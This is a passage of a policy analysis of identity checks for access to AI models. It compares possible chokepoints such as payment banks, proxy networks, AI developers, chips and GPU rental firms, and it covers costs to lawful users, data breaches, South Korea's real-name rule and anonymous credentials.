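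In most of these states, Pornhub complied by blocking everyone instead of checking ages, so the fall in searches partly reflects what people do when a site becomes unavailable. Pornhub did check ages in Louisiana, where its owner said that traffic fell by about 80 percent and that people had moved to sites without checks. The company opposes the laws and has an interest in that explanation, but the large fall suggests that many people will avoid a check even when the site remains open to them.

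A KYC rule for AI would probably also send many casual users to services without checks. The comparison with pornography sites may overstate how many, because those sites are close substitutes for one another, while a user who leaves a leading AI model usually gets a weaker one. For a simple task such as faking a receipt, though, the user may not notice the difference.

### Is a move to a weaker model a partial success?

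Forcing a refused user onto a weaker model could be considered a success, because that model fails more often and defenders gain time. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model, according to Fasano and colleagues. Identity checks help protect this kind of head start until an open model catches up.

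Repeated attempts can partly offset the weakness. If Kimi K3's one success in ten reflects its true success rate and attempts are independent, ten attempts would give it about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, each failure would give the defenders another chance to notice.

The opposing argument is that misuse moves to where nobody monitors it. Google can disable a hacking group's accounts and use what it learns to improve its safeguards, but it can do neither when the group runs an open model on a victim's server.

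An example with invented numbers shows how either argument can be right. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model and monitoring stops half of them, so 50 succeed. The provider then introduces an identity check. Thirty people give up, 40 move to a weaker open model, and 30 get past the check with borrowed identities. Monitoring stops 15 of those 30. If the open model is good enough for 24 of the 40 who moved, the number of successes falls from 50 to 39. If it is good enough for all 40, the number rises to 55.

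The check therefore does harm in this example if more than 35 of the 40 succeed with the open model. Whether it does harm depends on how many people give up, how well the provider's monitoring worked, and how much the task needs a leading model.

#### Casual misuse and fraud

An identity check probably reduces casual misuse overall, even if some of it moves elsewhere. The exception is misuse for which an easy, unfiltered tool already exists, such as making sexual images of a classmate. An identity check at a company whose model would have refused the request anyway does little to prevent such misuse.

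The rules would work less well against fraud. A year-old open model can write scam messages in many languages, and a fraudster has a financial reason to spend an afternoon finding one. Switching may also save them money. The main loss is that providers would no longer have the chance to connect many fraudulent accounts and warn others about the scheme.

#### Hacking

The NCSC's findings suggest that open models are already good enough for attacks on old, unpatched vulnerabilities, so identity checks at the leading companies would do little to stop these attacks.

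The six-month lag is more valuable where an attacker needs to find new flaws in well-defended software, but it helps only if defenders use the time to find and fix those flaws. In the Firefox test, the published fix helped a weaker model build the attack, so defenders who are slow to update can lose that advantage.

A state-backed group can rent, buy or steal enough chips to run the best open model, so losing an account may do it little harm. The provider's loss of monitoring probably matters more than the group's move to a weaker model. UNC6508 seems to have chosen an open model without an identity check forcing it to.

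#### Mass harm

A person trying to make a biological weapon may need help with many steps, and a weaker model could fail at one of them. Identity checks that keep them off the best closed models could therefore prevent a catastrophe, even if the checks did little to stop fraud. But moving them to an unmonitored model could also remove the only warning of an attack, especially if they are working alone and have told nobody.

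A user refused by identified providers lacks the help they need with the hardest steps until an open model becomes good enough to provide it. They can then download that model, and no later rule for inference providers can remove the copies people already have.

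## Which chokepoints have lasted?

Cutting off card payments has one of the best records among measures against the businesses that online criminals depend on. Starting in late 2011, it crippled the online trade in counterfeit software for at least several months. Seizures of hosting companies and residential proxy networks have damaged those businesses, but their customers usually found a similar service elsewhere within weeks or months.

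The few developers with the strongest closed AI models resemble the banks that handled the counterfeiters' payments. Small GPU rental firms are more like hosting companies, which a customer can replace quickly and cheaply.

### Four tests of durability

Four questions help predict whether pressure on a chokepoint will have a lasting effect. How many suppliers are there, including those that could step in? How long does it take an offender to replace one, and how much does it cost? Can a court or regulator make the suppliers act? Will anyone keep up the pressure after an initial success?

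Sustained pressure is easy to overlook because it depends on the enforcers rather than the offenders. Each round of enforcement takes staff time, and a company that helps may lose paying customers. Darknet markets were easy to replace, since vendors could reopen on another one within days.

### Card payments

Spam email in 2010 often advertised prescription drugs, replica watches and counterfeit software. The people sending it worked on commission for online stores, which took the orders and the money. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, mapped the companies behind the sites and made more than 100 purchases. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them.

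The spammers' other suppliers were easier to replace than their banks. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the web addresses, but there were about 900 accredited registrars to choose from. Addresses cost under $1 each in bulk, and a server at a crime-tolerant host could cost as little as $30 a month. Few banks would knowingly take such a customer, and opening an account took days or weeks. Some middlemen shared their own access to the card system with sellers, but Levchenko and colleagues could not find one that would do so in less than five days.

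Losing a bank was also expensive for sellers. If a customer disputes a charge after the seller has vanished, the seller's bank has to pay, so banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller whose account closes after a complaint may forfeit all the money held back, which *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports could exceed $1 million in many cases.

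#### What happened when banks closed the accounts

McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed 25 programmes that sold drugs and 15 that sold counterfeit software for about two years. The researchers tried to place 676 orders, and 429 went through. Card companies told them which bank had processed each payment.

From November 2011 they could also see the effect of complaints by brand owners. A brand owner would buy a fake product and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days.

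McCoy and colleagues compared 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had gone out of use without one. After a complaint, the next purchase from the same programme went through a new bank in 69 percent of cases and failed in 21 percent. Without a complaint, the figures were 45 percent and 18 percent. The complaints forced more sellers to change banks, but the failure rate was hardly higher.

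The results differed between the two trades. For counterfeit software, the next purchase failed after 6 of 16 complaints, or 38 percent, compared with 18 percent without a complaint. For drugs, it failed after 4 of 32, or 13 percent, which was below the usual rate. These numbers are small, but reports from inside the software trade support the result for software. In late November 2011, one software programme told its salespeople that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Somebody wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for such software. A week later, someone posted that every programme had closed.

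That was an exaggeration. At least two survived by no longer selling the complaining company's products, so the company had no grounds to complain about them.

McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and then each new account. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. The campaign against online pharmacies was less consistent, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable.

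The study ended in mid-2012, so it shows an effect on counterfeit software over about eight months, but not whether the trade later recovered. It also covered only Visa payments, though few of the drug sellers could take Mastercard at any given time.

#### How the sellers adapted

Surviving pharmacies began to disguise their business. Card payments include a code for the type of shop. In 2010, close to 90 percent of the pharmacies' payments had the correct code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 percent had a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Banks often closed such accounts as soon as they found out, so the disguise made sellers' access to the card system less reliable.

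Sellers also tried to keep investigators from making test purchases. One pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo ID, and one of its salespeople complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. That is one person's estimate, and customers have good reason not to send their ID to an illegal pharmacy, but it suggests that an identity check can put off many casual buyers.

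McCoy reports in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that by 2016, the companies that processed payments for counterfeiters had built systems to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Pressure on these companies still had enough effect that they worked to evade it, but it had become harder to apply.

### Cryptocurrency

People who earn cryptocurrency from crime usually need ordinary money eventually, and an exchange is the main place to get it. Large exchanges check their customers' identities. Chainalysis estimated that five services received over 70 percent of the illicit funds sent to be cashed out in 2023. However, smaller exchanges in places with weak rules can take over some of this business.

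#### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that observers can't match withdrawals to deposits. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Over the next 30 days, the money flowing into it fell by 68 percent, according to Chainalysis.

Some people kept using Tornado Cash after the US Treasury sanctioned it, because it is a program on a public blockchain and nobody can switch it off. North Korean hackers moved much of their money through another mixer, Sinbad, until American and European authorities closed it in November 2023. By March 2024 the hackers were using Tornado Cash again, according to the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic. A US appeals court later ruled that the Treasury could not impose these sanctions on a program that nobody owned, and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025.

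Tornado Cash failed the test of legal reach. The sanctions deterred people who wanted to obey the law, but hackers could ignore them.

#### Garantex and its successors

Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, kept trading for almost three years after the US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, mostly beyond the reach of American courts. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web addresses and servers, and Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar stablecoin, froze some of its funds. Garantex closed, but a new exchange, Grinex, soon took over its customers. The United States sanctioned Grinex that August.

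Some of this trade used A7A5, a digital token tied to the rouble that the Russian company A7 launched in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025. More than $100 billion passed through it in its first year. After American and European sanctions on exchanges, trading fell by 96 percent, according to 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from July.

Two weeks later the head of PSB, a Russian bank that serves the defence industry, boasted that the token had handled nearly $140 billion. That figure is a total since the launch and would stay the same if all trading stopped. It can therefore be true alongside Elliptic's finding that sanctions had nearly halted trading in the token, although Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, concludes that both can't be right.

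In October 2026 the United States blacklisted A7's payment platform, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Blacklists Russia’s A7 Payment Platform Over Alleged Sanctions Evasion* (2026). KuCoin later became the third major exchange that month to announce restrictions on users in Russia and Belarus, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026).

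If trading in A7A5 really has collapsed, the collapse came more than four years after the first sanctions on Garantex and took several rounds of action. Some of the money may have moved to other tokens or back to ordinary banks, so a 96 percent fall in A7A5 trading need not mean a similar fall in sanctions evasion.

### Hosting companies that tolerate crime

Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and promise to ignore complaints and police requests. The best-known early action against a host with many criminal customers came in November 2008, when two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian company whose servers controlled several large spam networks. Spam fell by more than half worldwide almost at once. According to Google's email filtering service, it was back to about its old level by late March 2009, some four months later.

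In October 2026 the FBI seized the web address of Virtualine, which had advertised hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities". *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that in January Virtualine had received complaints from authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia about a forum that used one of its internet addresses. It is too early to know the seizure's effect, but Virtualine also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech, so losing one web address may not stop it for long.

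Hosting is a poor chokepoint because criminals can replace it quickly. Levchenko and colleagues counted thousands of hosting providers, along with millions of hacked computers that criminals could use instead. A host that loses its servers can often rent more from an ordinary company that doesn't know what they are for.

### Residential proxy networks

A residential proxy network rents out the internet connections of households. Many of them don't know, because the software came hidden in a phone app or a cheap smart TV. Resellers of AI access use these networks, among other methods, to disguise where their traffic comes from.

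#### IPIDEA

In January 2026 Google disrupted the proxy network IPIDEA, which had 9 to 11 million active proxies a day and more than 550 hacking and fraud groups among its users, according to the security company GreyNoise. IPIDEA lost about 40 percent of its capacity. Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* reports that household connections showing signs of IPIDEA traffic fell by 46 percent between December and February, while similar traffic from data centres rose. GreyNoise said in a press release that operators had filled the gap with data-centre servers within weeks.

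That was still a partial success, because websites can recognise and block data-centre addresses more easily than household ones.

Rival residential proxy networks often rent out the same home internet connections. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared on supposedly competing networks. Across the industry, 46 percent of addresses appeared on more than one network. Closing one network therefore leaves many of its addresses available through others.

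#### NetNut

Many of IPIDEA's customers seem to have moved to NetNut, a network owned by a publicly traded Israeli company. Benjamin Brundage, who runs a firm that tracks proxies, said NetNut had "gained significant popularity" after the action against IPIDEA. On 2 July 2026 the FBI, with help from Google and others, seized hundreds of NetNut's web addresses (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*).

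Layer3 Intel had been seeing about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour, according to its *Measuring the NetNut takedown*. Within about 60 hours of the first decline, the number had fallen by 99.9 percent.

Layer3 Intel then looked for the missing addresses on other networks. Of those that NetNut had used in its last two days, 78.8 percent appeared on a rival network within 14 days. Household addresses change all the time, so some would have vanished anyway. The company therefore repeated the search for June, when nothing had happened to NetNut, and found that 86.3 percent appeared elsewhere. From the difference, it estimated that the seizure had removed about 1.06 million addresses from the market, or 3 percent of the 33 million that NetNut had used in the previous month.

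These figures count addresses, not devices. Google said the network had at least 2 million devices, each of which may use many addresses in a month. Layer3 Intel argues that Google's real aim was to protect its search results from automated copying. Layer3 Intel had itself been sending about two million requests an hour through NetNut, which is a reason to be cautious about its account of Google's motives, though less so about the counts.

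Google did not expect one seizure to be enough, because operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). A lasting effect would therefore require action against several connected networks. An indirect measure suggests that the industry is still growing. VPN Central's *Hackers Abuse Residential Proxy Networks to Hide Malicious Traffic* reports that Infoblox, a network security company, counted nearly 400 billion internet lookups a month related to residential proxies in January 2025 and more than 500 billion in April 2026, three months after the action against IPIDEA.

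#### A KYC rule at some sellers but not others

Two large proxy companies, Oxylabs and Luminati (now called Bright Data), hold video calls with all their customers and forbid them to resell access. Most of their competitors do neither, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

Yet in the two weeks after NetNut went offline, 28 percent of its recent addresses were available through Bright Data. Layer3 Intel also found that 59 percent of Bright Data's addresses appeared on at least one competing network. Someone who fails Bright Data's check can often rent the same household's connection from a competitor that doesn't check. This is about the closest thing in the record to a test of voluntary identity checks on a product that many companies sell. The checks may reduce misuse by Bright Data's customers, but they probably do little to reduce the misuse of proxies overall.

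### The strongest closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest closed models, pass most of the tests. They are few, and a newcomer would need billions of dollars and a great many chips to match them. All three are American, so US courts and regulators can reach them. If one of them bans someone for misuse, that person can try the other two, but after that must accept a weaker model.

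This is why the leading AI developers resemble the three banks in the spam trade. A counterfeiter could choose from thousands of banks in theory but only a handful in practice, and each refusal made the next account harder to get. If the developers shared information about banned customers, each ban would similarly remove one of a customer's few options.

The developers can also see more than the banks, which saw only a payment, perhaps with a false code. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank on the copying of American models, lists four kinds of evidence a developer can examine: what a customer asks for, who the account belongs to, where the connection comes from, and how the account behaves over time. A reseller can disguise the last three with bought accounts, proxies and a mixture of customers. But it can't hide what the request says, because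 the model has to receive the request to answer it.

#### Will the developers keep up the pressure?

The developers have a commercial reason to act against resellers who help competitors copy their models. But resellers plan for bans. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its running expenses. The leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has completed more than 50,000 transactions.

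An old experiment on Twitter shows how quickly the effect of a single mass suspension can fade. Researchers bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 merchants and helped the company find millions more, which it suspended. When the researchers bought more accounts immediately afterward, 90 percent didn't work on delivery, but two weeks later that had fallen to 50 percent. That is still a heavy loss for the merchants, but the drop suggests that a provider has to keep searching for new accounts.

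#### Where the comparison with banks fails

A thief can use a stolen AI account that has already passed every check, and may need it for only a few hours. Counterfeiters could sometimes borrow another business's card account, but they needed it to keep receiving money for weeks.

A banned AI customer also loses very little, usually no more than some unspent credit, whereas a counterfeiter's bank might keep $1 million. Bans would hurt resellers more if new business customers had to leave a deposit, though this would also burden honest start-ups.

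The most important difference is that banks' control over card payments did not weaken, while an AI developer's advantage in any given ability lasts only until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken several months. The developers as a group may remain a chokepoint for years, but only for whatever their newest models can do that open ones can't.

### Cloud companies and gateways

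The strongest models come from a few developers but reach customers by many routes. When somebody uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon can see the requests, but Anthropic may see little or nothing. Amazon promises customers not to share their requests or the answers with the models' developers. Someone misusing the models can therefore split the work among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon so that each sees only part of it.

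CNAS recommends a shared database in which companies would compare coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, as technology companies already do with terrorist material. It also wants the US government to confirm that such sharing would not break competition or privacy law, because legal doubts slow companies down. Without sharing of this kind, three or four separate companies are a weaker chokepoint than their small number suggests.

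CNAS points out that gateways have no duty to identify their customers to the companies running the models, and that they earn more by handling more requests. OpenAI's new approval requirement gives gateways a reason to cooperate, because a gateway that lost access to the leading models would have much less to sell.

Gateways on their own would be easy to replace, since anyone can download free software that does the same job, but the replacement also needs an account with a model provider. This chokepoint therefore depends almost entirely on the developers, and it doesn't work for open-weight models, which a gateway can get from many hosts. OpenAI's requirement has been in force only since November 2026, so there is no record of how well it works.

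### Payments for AI access

Money changes hands at two places in the resale trade, when the reseller pays the AI company and when the customer pays the reseller.

The AI company can refuse cards that look suspicious or don't match the account's name and country. This makes accounts more expensive to open, but merchants already supply resellers with foreign cards in bulk, and thieves use their victims' cards.

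Customers' payments to resellers look more promising, at least for resellers who take cards. Anthropic or OpenAI could copy the software manufacturer's method by buying a month of access, identifying the bank that received the payment and complaining to Visa. The purchase would cost perhaps $60, and the reseller could lose its ability to take cards. For the effect to last, the company would have to repeat this with every reseller it could find, and again whenever one opened a new account. No AI company appears to have tried this on a large scale.

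The method would be much less effective in China, where resellers take payment through WeChat or Alipay, as Dagher, Xiao and Feldman note. Although there are only two apps, compared with three banks, both answer to the Chinese government, which has mostly left small resellers alone. CNAS suggests that the US Treasury warn banks about the trade. A warning could affect resellers who move money abroad to pay for accounts.

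Other resellers take cryptocurrency. The counterfeiters who turned to Bitcoin in 2012 had little success because ordinary shoppers did not use it. Programmers looking for cheap AI access are probably more willing to pay that way.

### Advanced chips and large data centres

Advanced chips pass the first two tests even more clearly than AI models do. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a new factory takes years to build. US export law applies to the chips wherever they go. A large data centre is also hard to hide or move.

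The pressure has been less consistent. Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the system, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. Companies could reasonably expect the policy to change again.

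Smuggling is the other weakness. CNAS lists it among the ways Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power, along with renting chips abroad and using Chinese-made ones. How much it matters depends on what the controls are for. A laboratory training a leading model needs many thousands of chips, so smugglers would have to bring in a large and steady supply, while someone running an open-weight model needs about eight. A control that stopped 99 percent of smuggled chips would badly hinder the laboratory but still let through enough for many misusers.

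Chip controls can therefore slow the development of new models, including open ones that misusers would later download, but they are a poor way to deal with the misusers themselves. The November rule's control on remote access, for example, applies only to data centres that provide the equivalent of hundreds of chips to companies based in China and other listed places.

### Small GPU rental firms

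Like a host in the spam trade, a small GPU rental firm sells a standard product that many others offer. If it asks for a passport, a customer can copy the model files to another firm's server and get the same answers, possibly on the same day. One firm's refusal therefore matters little, and firms outside the United States and its allies may be hard for American regulators to reach.

If a large data centre refused to serve unidentified customers, a small firm could rent its chips and sublet them to those customers, just as NetNut's proxy capacity reached customers under other brands. A rule would therefore have to hold each firm responsible for its resellers, as the Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have done.

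The comparison probably understates what a rule could do. Proxy operators can add millions of smart TVs to their networks, but smart TVs can't run a large AI model. Servers with eight advanced chips are expensive, and somebody has to buy, house and power them. A rule that covered every firm with such servers in the main countries would leave customers fewer alternatives than they have in web hosting, though firms elsewhere could still serve many of them. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a customer banned by one GPU firm finds another.

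### Downloaded weights

Downloaded weights fail every test, because anyone with a copy can keep using it and make another at almost no cost.

The only real chokepoint for open-weight models comes before release. Few companies can train a leading one, and each could decide to withhold it or test it first. But most of the best ones come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, over whom American law has little force. After release, the remaining controls are on the large servers needed to run the biggest versions.

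### Ranking the chokepoints in AI

The ranking below orders the chokepoints by how long sustained pressure on each would probably hinder people who misuse AI models, rather than companies that train them. "Evidence" means that someone has observed what happens at that chokepoint in AI. "Analogy" means that the ranking relies on the record of banks, hosts or proxy networks.

| Rank | Point of control | Main strength | Main weakness | Basis |
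|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers of the strongest closed models | Few suppliers, who can read the requests | Stolen accounts, and open models that catch up within months | Evidence that monitoring finds large networks and that resellers return; analogy with banks for a lasting effect |
| 2 | Approved gateways | They depend on the same few developers | Little power over open models; free software can replace them | Analogy; the approval rule is too new to judge |
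| 3 | Card payments to resellers | Test purchases are cheap, and losing a bank is costly | Chinese payment apps and cryptocurrency | Analogy with counterfeit software |
| 4 | Large data centres and advanced chips | Very few chip makers, and years to replace them | Running a model takes few chips, so a little smuggling is enough | Evidence on supply; analogy for the effect on misuse |
| 5 | Payments to AI providers | Providers can refuse suspicious cards | Merchants supply cards in bulk, and thieves use the victim's | Evidence from the resale trade |
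| 6 | Small GPU rental firms | Servers for large models are expensive | Many interchangeable firms, some out of reach | Analogy with hosts and proxy networks |
| 7 | Downloaded weights | None after release | Unlimited copies and no supplier to regulate | Evidence; users already run them without a provider |

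## What do the checks cost lawful users, and can they be made private?

For most lawful users, an identity check takes a few minutes and leaves a copy of their identity documents with another company. A minority lose access altogether. Anonymous credentials let people prove that they have passed a check without revealing who they are. They could prevent much of the loss of privacy, but investigators would also lose most of the record they want from a KYC rule.

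### Who loses when anonymous access ends?

Anthropic says its check usually takes less than five minutes, but the user needs an undamaged government photo ID and a phone or computer with a camera. It doesn't accept temporary paper IDs, so a person waiting for a replacement licence may have no acceptable ID. No AI company appears to publish how many people fail its check because they lack an accepted document.

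Identity checks can do more than inconvenience journalists and dissidents. In November 2010 Facebook removed "We are all Khaled Said", an Egyptian protest page with more than 400,000 fans, because its administrator used a pseudonym. Caragliano recounts in *Real Names and Responsible Speech* that the page went down on election day, when it was supposed to be used to collect evidence of fraud. Facebook restored it after someone in the United States stood in as administrator.

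Conversations with an AI model can be just as sensitive. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying of users' chats that, in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that."

A researcher in China can't pass Anthropic's check without lying, and the usual alternative is a reseller who can read everything the researcher types. OpenAI's check is awkward for a freelance developer with several clients, because each person can verify only one account or organisation. A start-up that runs models for others would have to pay to check its own customers.

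Some lawful users lose access because a company wrongly flags them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Users filed 52,000 appeals in that earlier period, and about 1,700 of them, or 3.3 percent, succeeded, according to company data reproduced by No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) puts the share at 4.2 percent for late 2024.

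We can't tell from these figures how many bans were mistakes. Many of the accounts probably belonged to spammers and resellers who never appealed, and some innocent users may not have appealed either. If Anthropic restored the same share of banned accounts in early 2026 as in late 2025, it restored about 13,000. Most of the bans probably had nothing to do with ID checks, but a strict KYC rule would make a mistaken ban harder to escape.

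### Breaches of identity data

On 31 August 2026, a journalist learned of a new criminal service called Nexus that was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found nine of its author's friends and relatives in the collection, and all nine had been travelling on or near the dates on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz, which IDScan.net, an identity verification company in New Orleans, listed as a client. The FBI opened an investigation into an apparent breach involving IDScan.net, and Nexus disappeared soon after the story was published.

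Zyphe, a company that sells identity checks, points out that the scans the journalist traced came from in-person checks, not online ones. IDScan.net's notice mentions names and identification numbers, whereas Nexus advertised images of the documents.

Criminals can use a stolen licence to apply for credit in its owner's name. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, also worried about people in hiding, such as those who have fled domestic violence or entered witness protection. They can change their names but usually not their faces.

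*88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) reports Mysterium VPN's count of 88 such incidents since 2011. In 41 of them, the exposed data included documents, selfies, fingerprints or other biometric records. Mysterium sells a privacy product, so it has an interest in alarming people, and its list mixes very different events. For example, it includes Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, for exposing its website's configuration, which is much less serious than leaking customers' passports.

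Some of the largest figures are also disputed. *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that investigators found about a billion records from 26 countries in an open database, which they attributed to the verification company IDMerit. Zyphe's *KYC IDV Breach Tracker* notes that IDMerit denies the data were its own.

In the Discord breach, about 70,000 government IDs leaked from an outside support company. They belonged to users who had challenged the result of an age check. An AI company could likewise delete ID images promptly from its main system and still leave copies with the people who handle appeals.

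### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required its busiest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a public comment. People could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep their details until six months after the post came down.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, measured the rule's effect on swearing in a large portal's political forum, where people used nicknames. The share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after. Over the same dates a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 percent. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

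The fall on the portal may partly reflect a change in who was posting. When Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn before the rule, the occasional posters among them became less likely to swear again, while the heaviest posters became more likely to. The number of participants did not fall. The number of posts dropped at first but later rose well above its old level, probably because of political events.

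People may have sworn less after the rule without becoming much less malicious. The Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent, according to Poynter (2012). Caragliano cites another study in which moderators on two big portals deleted about 5 percent of posts both before and after the rule.

China's later real-name rules also had mixed effects. Li and Hui studied 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums and found that a 2017 rule reduced piracy very briefly and increased it in the long run. But *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* found that real-name checks improved the quality of information on a Chinese investment site, compared with a rival that introduced them at a different time.

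#### The 2011 breach

In July 2011 hackers stole data on an estimated 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites run by one company in South Korea, which had about 49 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, email addresses, and encrypted passwords and resident registration numbers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Get Personal Information on 35 Million South Korean Users*. Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argues that the real-name rule made the breach worse. Within weeks of the breach, the government was planning to abolish the rule.

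The rule may not be solely to blame because, according to Cho and Kim, most large Korean sites already checked registration numbers at sign-up before 2007.

#### Why the court struck the rule down

The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the identity-check rule in August 2012, before the government acted, in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*. The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but thought the state could pursue it by less intrusive means. Police could often trace an offender through a network address, and websites could remove illegal posts. An offender could also defeat the identity check by using somebody else's name and registration number.

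The judges also found that the rule had driven users to foreign websites. Google, for instance, turned off uploads and comments on its Korean YouTube site instead of checking identities, and users got around this by changing their country setting. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number could not post on Korean sites. Yet the regulator had no evidence that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly.

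The court was protecting anonymous public speech, so its reasoning doesn't fully apply to someone who privately asks a model for code. A rule that applied only to dangerous abilities would also affect far fewer people. But the objections that users can switch to foreign services or use other people's names apply to AI almost unchanged.

### People whose faces and papers others use

A KYC rule creates demand for other people's identities. Resellers of AI access already recruit people in poorer countries to pass photo checks, and the images of their faces can be worth more after the AI account closes. Qian warns that criminals could use these images to fabricate employment records or make deepfakes.

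If the provider allows one account per person, the recruit may also be unable to open their own later, because somebody has already used their identity to open one or got them banned. Better detection of fake faces could increase demand for real ones. Nobody appears to have counted the recruits, and an AI company assessing the harm its checks cause has little reason to include them, because most will never be its customers.

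### How an anonymous credential works

An ordinary check tells the provider who the customer is, although the provider may only need to know that somebody trustworthy has checked them. An anonymous credential separates the two facts. The simplest kind relies on a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a message without seeing it:

1. The issuer, perhaps a government office or a bank, checks a person's passport once.
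2. The person's phone picks a random number, called a token, and disguises it.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number.
4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token.
5. The person shows the token and signature to the AI provider, which checks the signature and records the token as spent.

A toy example shows why the issuer can't recognise the token later. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. The token is 5. To disguise the token, the phone picks 2, cubes it to get 8, and multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, which leaves 7. The issuer signs 7 and returns 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14 cubed leaves 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28 during signing, so it has no record of the token or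 its final signature.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the provider sees only 5 and 14. With a different disguise, the same 7 could have hidden a different token, so comparing records would not link the two pairs. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the issuer's secret. Privacy Pass, a system for recognising honest users without identifying them, is built on one-time tokens of this kind, according to *Non-Interactive Blind Signatures from RSA Assumption and More* (Hanzlik, Paracucchi and Zanotto, 2025).

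The issuer can set a rate limit by giving each person, say, 100 tokens a day. A longer-lasting credential uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a different tag for each of the day's 100 permitted requests, and the provider rejects any tag it has already received.

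An issuer can also revoke credentials by publishing a coded list of the cancelled ones and requiring the phone to prove, in addition, that its own is not on the list. *ACT Demo*, a trial of anonymous credits by the internet company Cloudflare, lets the issuer reduce the value of revoked tokens to zero.

Persona has built a related system for age checks. According to Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026), Persona can bill a business for a check without being able to tell which business received a particular person's result. The business learns only that the user is over 18, for example. Anthropic's current arrangement is much less private, because Anthropic can look at the images Persona holds.

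This technology is not new or especially obscure, but Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) note in *πCreds* that decentralised credential systems have seen little use in practice. The EU's digital identity scheme may change that. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), credentials that neither the issuer nor the website can use to profile people are ideal for the scheme.

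### Proof of personhood and anonymous payment

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a distinct human without revealing their name. World ID, the best-known system, scans a person's irises with a device called an Orb, checks that the person has not enrolled before, and issues a credential. This would let a provider limit each person to one account, but a criminal could still get a credential, and the provider would have no name to screen against a sanctions list.

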